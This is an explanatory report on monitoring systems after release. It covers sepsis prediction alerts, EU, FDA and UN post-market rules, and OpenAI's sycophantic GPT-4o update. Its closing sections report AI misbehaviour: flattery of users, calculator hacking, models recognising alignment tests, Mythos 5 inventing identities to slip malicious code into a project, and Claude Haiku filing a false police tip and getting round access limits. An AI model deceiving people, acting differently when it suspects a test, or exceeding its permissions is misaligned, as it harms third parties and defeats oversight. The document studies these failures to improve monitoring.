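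Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, ran its retrained version and stored the scores without showing them to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 198,494 visits there in 2024. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition that Epic had used in training. At the score threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases, half of them at least 3.4 hours before onset. But it flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of those involved sepsis.

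Dutta and colleagues' finding of no significant loss of accuracy before treatment holds for scores from before the first antibiotics or blood cultures. With scores from before the first lactate test, a measure that gives more weight to false alarms improved, but the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. The new version may therefore still get some help from doctors' suspicions, though far less than the original did.

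The number of sepsis cases also depends on the definition used. In the same visits, the researchers counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the CDC's definition and 2,366 under the one that Medicare, the government health insurer, uses for quality reports. If a hospital changed its definition, the alarm's measured accuracy could change even though the patients and the model stayed the same.

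Alerts can also look much better when researchers count them once per stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local training at Tufts Medicine, another Massachusetts system. Judged by the highest score in each stay, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one. When it was judged every hour by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours to spare their staff. Muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, useful one.

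The count per stay suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watchlist, and the hourly count suits one that calls a nurse to the bedside for every alarm. The hourly result at Tufts is unusually poor. The other two studies found 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions, but they used locally trained versions and different methods.

Epic said in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organizations were still using the original.

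### Treatment that changes the answer

Once staff can see the alerts, patients' records no longer show what would have happened without them. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, and the model flags 1,000 of them. Without alerts, 200 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others would develop sepsis. The model's actual positive predictive value is 20% (200/1,000), and its sensitivity is 67% (200/300).

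Doctors respond to the alerts with early antibiotics, which prevent sepsis in 80 of the 200 flagged patients who would have developed it. The record shows only the other 120 cases among the flagged patients, so the positive predictive value appears to be 12% and the sensitivity 55%. If the antibiotics had prevented all 200 cases, every alert would look false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates this effect and warns that a hospital might update or abandon a model that is working well. Retraining on such records would also train the new model to treat patients whose sepsis was prevented as if they had never been at risk.

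Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, the record shows a case of sepsis and a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy of the new version, which was sending alerts during their study. This effect may also have favoured the new version over the original, which was running but sent no alerts.

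The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which they find somewhat reassuring, but the two effects can cancel out. If alerts prevent 80 cases and create 80 doubtful ones, the total stays the same and the model still appears to have a positive predictive value of 20%, even though 160 patients have the wrong label. The earlier rates also date from when the original version was sending alerts. Mass General Brigham's silent test is better evidence that the improvement is real, because its scores could not influence treatment.

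When both the doctors and the model miss a case of sepsis, the patient may receive no cultures or antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 then doesn't count the case. Doctors could find some of these patients by reviewing a random sample of records, including those of patients the model didn't flag. They could also identify patients who received antibiotics for no good reason, but they could not tell which flagged patients would have developed sepsis without treatment.

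### Withholding some alerts

The most direct remedy is to withhold the alerts for a random group of flagged patients and count how many develop sepsis. Suppose a hospital flags 10,000 patients a year and withholds the alert for 1,000 of them. If 15% of those 1,000 develop sepsis, the hospital can estimate the alarm's positive predictive value at 15%, to within about two percentage points.

About 150 people with sepsis would then have gone without a warning. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Suppose that an alert would have brought treatment forward by an hour for a third of the 150, and that one in ten of these patients would have died even with the alert. Withholding the alerts would then lead to roughly one more death every five years. This estimate is very rough, but an ethics committee would need one like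 it.

Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes more ethically problematic as staff come to rely on an alarm and it becomes standard care. The best time to withhold alerts is therefore before anyone depends on them. When nobody knows whether an alarm helps, as with the original model, withholding its alerts for some patients is easier to defend than exposing all patients to its false alarms. A silent trial before launch gives similar information without taking anything away from patients, but its results become outdated when the patients change, as they did in 2020, or the hospital retrains the model.

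Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the prevented cases instead. The correction for the positive predictive value amounts to:

true value = observed value + (cases prevented by alerts ÷ number of alerts)

In the example, 0.12 + 80/1,000 gives the correct positive predictive value of 0.20. To estimate the 80, the hospital needs to know how many more patients received treatment because of the alarm, and how often that treatment prevents sepsis. If 400 more patients received treatment and it prevented sepsis in one in five of them, it prevented 80 cases. If the hospital wrongly assumed one in ten, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 0.16. Such errors are likely because doctors treat the sickest patients first, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients makes treatment look less effective than it is.

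The method worked well in simulations, but it assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit an alarm that recalculates its score several times an hour.

The negative predictive value needs no correction if each alert affects only the patient it flags. A hospital can therefore monitor how often unflagged patients develop sepsis, and investigate if that rate rises. On a busy ward, however, alerts may also affect other patients. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms can draw staff away from patients the model has not flagged.

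### Monitoring in hospitals

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Michigan's response in 2020 was reactive, since it began with complaints from nurses.

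Control charts, which hospitals can borrow from manufacturing, show when a measurement moves outside its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that factories have more uniform data than hospitals and more control over how they collect it. Medical outcomes can also take a long time to appear. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, the paper suggests also checking how well the scores predict five-day survival, so that a fault shows up sooner.

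Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices the agency has authorized. They describe a monitor that signals in real time when confidence in a result is low, and they want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after release. The American College of Radiology has a registry, Assess-AI, for AI tools in imaging.

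A registry that pools data from many hospitals can reveal changes too small for one hospital to notice, and can show whether a problem is local. During the pandemic, Michigan would have learned within weeks from a shared count of sepsis alerts that other hospitals had the same surge. Pooling does not correct for the alerts' effect on outcomes, because that effect distorts the data from every hospital where staff act on the alerts. For a sepsis alarm, a registry would also need the times of each alert and of the first order for tests or treatment, and results from hospitals that run the model silently.

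## Legal duties to check a system after release

The hospitals that checked their sepsis alarms did so largely on their own initiative. Some laws now require makers to do part of that work. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a product after selling it, which it calls post-market monitoring. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI agree updates with it in advance. The United Nations regulation of June 2026 requires manufacturers of self-driving vehicles to write a safety case and report on how the vehicles perform on the road.

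| | EU AI Act | FDA change plan | UN driving regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the maker write down its assumptions? | Only indirectly, in the monitoring plan and technical documentation | It writes down planned changes and tests, but not how it expects people to use the device | Largely, in the safety case and the operational design domain |
| Who collects the data? | The provider, partly from its customers | The maker, for each planned change | The manufacturer, from its vehicles |
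| What triggers action? | Failure to meet the Act's requirements, or a serious incident | The maker's decision to change the device | A safety-relevant occurrence on the road |
| Who sees the results? | The provider, and national authorities after a serious incident | Mainly the maker | The manufacturer, its auditors and the authorities |

### Monitoring under Article 72

The AI Act's main safety requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, policing or education (Annex III). Others are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products (Annex I). A provider is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

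The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the official text as amended in July 2026, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data must let them judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. They must set out how they will do this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

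Article 72 requires providers to look for a decline in performance before anyone is hurt. However, it sets no thresholds and does not require providers to list their assumptions, so a provider might reasonably think that tracking accuracy is enough. Tracking accuracy alone might not have revealed the surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020.

The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, which could have filled this gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, on the grounds that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is fair, since a hiring tool and a heart monitor need different measures. But a voluntary template could still have a row for each assumption, with columns for the measure, the limit and the person who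 must act.

### When the EU duties begin

The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Most of the rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the later dates for incident reporting too, but Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says both articles began to apply on 2 August 2026 for many Annex I products. The two sources disagree because the amendments postponed three sections of Chapter III, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. The amendments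 were meant to give companies more time, but on a literal reading they brought these duties forward by a year for some products.

The later dates make more sense for Article 72. The postponed sections include the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The amended Act also exempts systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A system that went on sale in September 2026 would fall under this exemption, so it is hard to see who would have to comply with Article 72 before December 2027.

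Under the exemption, a provider that sells one unit before the deadline can also keep selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't change the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) But a system can become less safe without any change to its design, as the warehouse cart did. Medical devices have their own surveillance rules, which partly fill this gap, but an older hiring tool may have no equivalent.

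The cart itself would probably count as machinery, and since the amendments, Articles 72 and 73 no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission has to write corresponding duties into the machinery rules, and these duties must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

A serious incident under the AI Act is one in which a system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out how quickly the provider must report it to the authority in the country where it happened:

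- within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement;
- within ten days if someone has died;
- within 15 days in other cases.

These time limits are maximums, and the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The time runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so a long search for the cause does not extend it. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

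The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a learned model, this means keeping the exact version that was running, because retraining would overwrite the evidence. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately.

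Under Article 73, makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU medical-device law already requires them to report deaths and injuries.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It released a draft and a reporting form for consultation that September. *AI Act* (2025), the consultation notice, lists the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft.

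### Agreeing updates with the FDA in advance

An American maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before it significantly changes a medical device. This is slow for a maker that wants to retrain a model several times a year, and may discourage it from correcting a decline in the model's performance. The maker can avoid these repeat applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can then make the changes listed in it.

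According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should contain the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). For each change, the maker explains which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version has to pass and how it will release the update. The device has to keep its intended use, so a maker could plan to retrain a model for a new scanner but not to turn it into a test for a different disease.

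The maker and the FDA agree on the pass marks before anyone has seen the new version, so the maker cannot quietly lower them when a model fails to meet them. The plan also specifies which evidence the maker has to redo after an update, much as Picardi and colleagues proposed for AMLAS.

But the plan applies only when the maker decides to change the device. It does not require the maker to check whether patients have changed or doctors have started to ignore the alerts. The plans are also optional. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities. The FDA sees the plan but does not routinely review the results of each update made under it. A separate rule does require makers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days.

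Since 2025 the FDA has paid more attention to how AI devices perform in real use. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that makers describe in their applications how they will monitor performance. In September 2025 it asked the public which measures people use to detect a decline in the performance of deployed AI devices, where the data come from and what should trigger a response. A monitoring duty would have to specify these things, but the FDA presented the request as a discussion, not a proposal for new rules.

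### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely related texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) is for countries such as Japan and the members of the EU, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

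According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. The safety case must show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Sidley, the draft global text contains general requirements, such as not causing a collision, but no numerical targets. The draft also requires periodic independent audits, internal and external, of how the manufacturer manages safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life.

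Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report these to the authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that the reports must cover both "critical" and "significant" occurrences. Manufacturers must also use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis, which makes the UN rules closer to a dynamic safety case than Article 72 or the FDA's plans are. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it, so an investigator would not depend entirely on the company's own account.

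Without numerical targets, how a driving record is judged depends largely on the thresholds the manufacturer chooses and whether the authority questions them. One company could treat its record as evidence that a claim had failed, while another treated a similar record as normal. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, nevertheless supports the draft's focus on performance over prescriptive rules. That approach suits a technology whose designs differ so much, but authorities need enough expertise to challenge a safety case.

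UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month. This looks too early for Regulation 185, because the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation was probably not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations' notification (2026) still calls the text a draft and quotes the treaty's rule that a regulation does not bind countries that have notified their disagreement.

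The Global Technical Regulation changes a country's law only if that country's government adopts it. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy it into its own regulations, though American companies may still follow it to sell the same vehicles elsewhere. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

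### An X-ray model that gets worse

Suppose a company sells a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model found 92% of confirmed cases in tests, and the company declared that it would find at least 90%. Every quarter, hospitals send the company the images from 300 confirmed cases. Under its monitoring plan, the company must investigate if the model finds fewer than 264 of them (88%). If the model's true detection rate were still 92%, this would happen by chance less than once in 100 quarters.

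In one quarter, the model finds only 252 of 300 cases, or 84%. The maker separates the results by type of X-ray machine. On the older machines, the model finds 184 of 200 cases, still 92%. On a new type that several hospitals have just bought, it finds 68 of 100.

Under the AI Act, once its rules apply, the maker would have to compare these results with the accuracy it declared. The model no longer meets that level, so the maker would have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately. The quickest remedy is to block images from the new machines and tell the hospitals why. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. If a patient had died after the model missed a collapsed lung, the maker would also have to report the death under EU medical-device law, which likewise allows up to ten days.

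Suppose a maker's change plan in the United States allows it to retrain its model for new X-ray machines. The retrained model must find at least 450 of 500 confirmed cases from the new machine, and its performance on the older machines may drop by no more than one percentage point. If it finds 455 cases and drops by half a point, the maker can release it without another application. If it finds only 445, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

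The pass mark of 450 out of 500 is less strict than it looks, because a model that really finds only 88.5% of cases would still reach it about one time in six. Raising the mark to 460 would reduce that chance to about 1%, but a model as good as the original would then fail nearly half the time. The maker needs more test cases to avoid both passing a worse model and failing a good one, and it is better to discover this while writing the plan than after retraining.

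In this example, the AI Act requires the maker to look for the decline, and the FDA's change plan lets it release a tested remedy quickly. A maker with only a change plan might never have collected the 300 cases. In the EU, the retrained model might need a new assessment if it counts as a substantial modification, though the Act exempts some changes that the provider of a continuously learning system specified at the start.

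### Small firms and customers' data

Critics of such duties usually say they burden small companies most, because a firm with ten employees needs much the same plan as one with 10,000. EU lawmakers have accepted part of this argument. Monitoring only has to be proportionate, and a company that already monitors a product under other EU law can add the AI Act's requirements to its existing system. The 2026 amendments also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler form of quality management that was previously limited to the smallest ones.

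These concessions reduce the paperwork, but a small firm also has fewer cases to learn from. If the X-ray company received only 30 confirmed cases a quarter and investigated after five misses, it would detect the fall from 92% to 84% only about half the time and raise a false alarm in about 9% of normal quarters. Pooling data with other companies or through a registry would help such a firm more than a shorter form.

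Most of the data belong to the provider's customers, the deployers. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide data, but sensitive operational data from police and other law-enforcement users are excluded. Protecting criminal investigations is reasonable, but the provider of a face-recognition system may then learn least about the uses in which a mistake could lead to an arrest. Other deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. A provider can therefore request the data it needs in both the instructions and the sales contract.

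Privacy law is another obstacle because it restricts the use of data on ethnicity, which a provider needs to check whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups equally. The European Union now allows providers and deployers to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and when other data would not be enough.

Driving data are easier to obtain because the vehicle records them and a robotaxi company often owns the fleet. The European Union's separate rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to report operational data to the approval authorities.

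### Incidents that nobody reports

A provider has to judge whether its own system contributed to an incident, and it has a financial interest in concluding that the system did not. That conclusion is easier to defend when the system is opaque. The provider may also never hear about the incident. For example, if an X-ray model and a tired doctor both miss a collapsed lung, the hospital may record a human error and not tell the provider.

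The EU rules offer some protection against this. An incident is reportable even if the AI system contributed only indirectly, and the provider must report it promptly once a causal link is reasonably likely. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance would also make deployers responsible for reporting if the provider does not answer them within 24 hours. This would help when a provider ignores its customers, but not when the hospital never recognized an error as the model's.

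The EU and UN rules are so new that there is little direct evidence on whether the checks they require find problems. The best comparison is the American requirement for self-driving companies to report crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used those reports to check Waymo's safety record, but the reports did not reveal the school-bus violations, because the cars had hit nobody.

A duty that applies only after someone is injured therefore helps measure known kinds of harm but is poor at revealing new faults early. Article 72 could reveal them earlier because it covers performance as well as incidents, although the provider normally keeps the results. The UN rules could also do so if authorities treat a dangerous traffic violation as a significant occurrence even when nobody is hurt.

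### Reports that never reach the safety argument

A company can report every incident on time without updating its safety case. One department may report incidents to the authority while another maintains the safety case, and perhaps neither checks which assumption an incident contradicts. Boeing, for example, recorded its test pilot's slow response to MCAS but did not change the hazard rating.

The EU AI Act's risk management rules require providers to use monitoring data when they look for further risks, which should bring new hazards into the analysis. But the Act does not require a safety case, so if an assumption fails, there may be no record of which claims depended on it. An engineer would have to reconstruct those links, as Kelly and McDermid found at Rolls-Royce.

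The UN rules provide a better starting point, because the same manufacturer must maintain the safety case and investigate the occurrences. In the spring of 2026, regulators were still working on how to explain the connection between these duties. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a European Commission proposal to clarify in the guidance how monitoring and reporting lead to analysis, system updates and improvement. The proposal also removed the word "expected", to avoid implying an obligation. The regulation itself still requires a process for learning from occurrences, but a manufacturer could have such a process and seldom use it.

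Auditors could test whether monitoring informs the safety case by choosing 20 past reports and asking the manufacturer to show which claim each one affected and what engineers did about it. "No change" would be an acceptable answer if someone had recorded the reason at the time. If the manufacturer could not trace most of the reports to a claim, the monitoring would fail the test, even if every report had met its deadline.

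Authorities also need to share what they learn, because a country that accepts another's approval may not hear about later faults. Under a proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs for the older UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, approval authorities would have 14 days to upload information about remedial action to a shared database. A manufacturer's fix in one country could then prompt authorities in another to check whether the same assumption had failed on their own roads.

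## The flattering ChatGPT update and feedback from general-purpose models

A missed case is a clear failure for an X-ray model, but failure is harder to define for a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people use for homework, computer code and personal advice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Tests before release had looked good, but the new version flattered people and encouraged them in bad decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its researchers have since developed a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave and to check the forecast after release.

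### Training on thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. Their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

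The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

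Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's maths, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. The results generally looked good, but no test in the release process tracked flattery. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process.

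The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tested the model by hand said that it felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed this vague doubt against the encouraging test results and decided to release the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

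OpenAI had assumed that its existing tests and its users' approval would reveal harmful flattery, but none of the tests measured it, and flattery could raise approval. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 conversations involve someone with a dangerous plan. The old model questions the plan and gets a thumbs-up from half of these people, while the new one praises it and gets a thumbs-up from nine in ten. If approval in the other 990 conversations rises from 80% to 82%, overall approval rises from 79.7% to 82.1%, partly because of the harmful answers.

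The user trial was also less independent of the training than it looked, because thumbs-up ratings were used in both. The training signal and the trial had the same weakness, like the two barriers on the taxiing aircraft that both fail on dark evenings.

### Withdrawal within days

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT gave someone pretending to have an eating disorder the affirmations they requested, which celebrated hunger and dizziness. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

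OpenAI responded quickly partly because it had a working older version and could move all users back to it. The fault was also easy to notice, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations and users complained. They would have been much less likely to report a fault that appeared once in a million conversations, or one they enjoyed.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was qualitative, such as testers' doubts. This promise is probably the most useful of the changes, because a tester can notice something that nobody has written a test for.

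None of them fully deals with harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Someone who enjoys a week of flattery may be worse off after six months of it, and by then OpenAI may have replaced the model.

### Forecasts from real conversations

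A test for flattery helps catch flattering models, but the next update may go wrong in some other way. OpenAI's researchers therefore began testing new models on real conversations. They published an early version of the method, called production evaluations, in late 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) measured how well a successor to that method predicts misbehaviour.

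Suppose someone asked the older model GPT-5.2 about a rash, read the answer and then asked whether to see a doctor. The researchers cut the conversation off after that second question and have the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply. They repeat this for a large random sample of conversations. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model grader counts the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

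To protect privacy, they automatically removed account details and other identifying information, and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products that use OpenAI's models. That left about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

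The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. In 13 cases a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused problems before, were right in 7, about what chance would give. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and their correlation with those rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

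The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tested the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Forecasts are most useful when rates change substantially, and the simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

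The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find out why, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had already had with GPT-5.4, so any difference between the simulated and real rates pointed to a fault in the simulation. Without that fault, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the software generating the simulated replies differed from the software in ChatGPT, and have since corrected this.

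This is through-life assurance applied to a test method. Williams and colleagues found the weakness because they had finalized their predictions before looking at the operational results. However, the predictions used an improvement to the method made after GPT-5.4 came out, so OpenAI did not have these exact figures when it decided to release the model.

They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over one model's life than between one model and the next. This may come partly from changes to the system prompt and partly from changes in what people ask. A forecast that is good on release day can therefore be wrong a month later, even if nobody has retrained the model.

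Deployment simulation could have caught the flattery of April 2025 if a grader had counted it or the audit had flagged it as new. There is still little evidence that the audit works. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers. Deployment simulation also generates only the next reply, so it may miss a model that becomes more flattering as a conversation goes on. In preliminary experiments, generating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

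### When a model suspects a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations, simulated conversations, and two kinds of alignment test, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. One tests for scheming (secretly working against the developers) and the other for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score). Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged the results.

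| Setting | Judge thought it was a test | Model's reasoning mentioned being tested | Model's reasoning discussed how it would be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Newer models more often raise the possibility in their reasoning that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

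OpenAI said in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, though a model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of tasks when it does not suspect a test and in 0.1% when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, the measured rate would be about 0.18%. In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 2%, about 11 times the measured rate.

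In July 2026, during an AISI test with access to the real internet, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that it invented several identities to persuade one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was real.

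Replaying real conversations reduces the cues a model can pick up, at least for now. But two of the measures in the table rely on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss any suspicion it did not write down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

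### A false police tip

Simulation is harder for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had little information to work from. When that model had the original session, a copy of the code and records of past responses, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

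In an Anthropic test that reached live systems on 18 July 2026, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

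Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had filtered it out as spam and spent no time on it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes this and similar cases, some on American government websites. In one, a model used a flaw in a university's server to run commands and finish a calculation. In others, models got round a fee or an access restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the cases known so far support that. But minimal impact is weak evidence of good control, because a spam filter at the police department, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, stopped the false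 tip.

Anthropic had the evidence all along in its transcripts of what the models did. It began reviewing them on 23 July, five days after the tip, and in that earlier review it found attacks on real companies' systems dating back to April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives an idea of the scale. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read them all. Software therefore has to do most of the searching, but somebody has to tell it what to look for, and a search for cyberattacks could easily miss a form that a model had completed.

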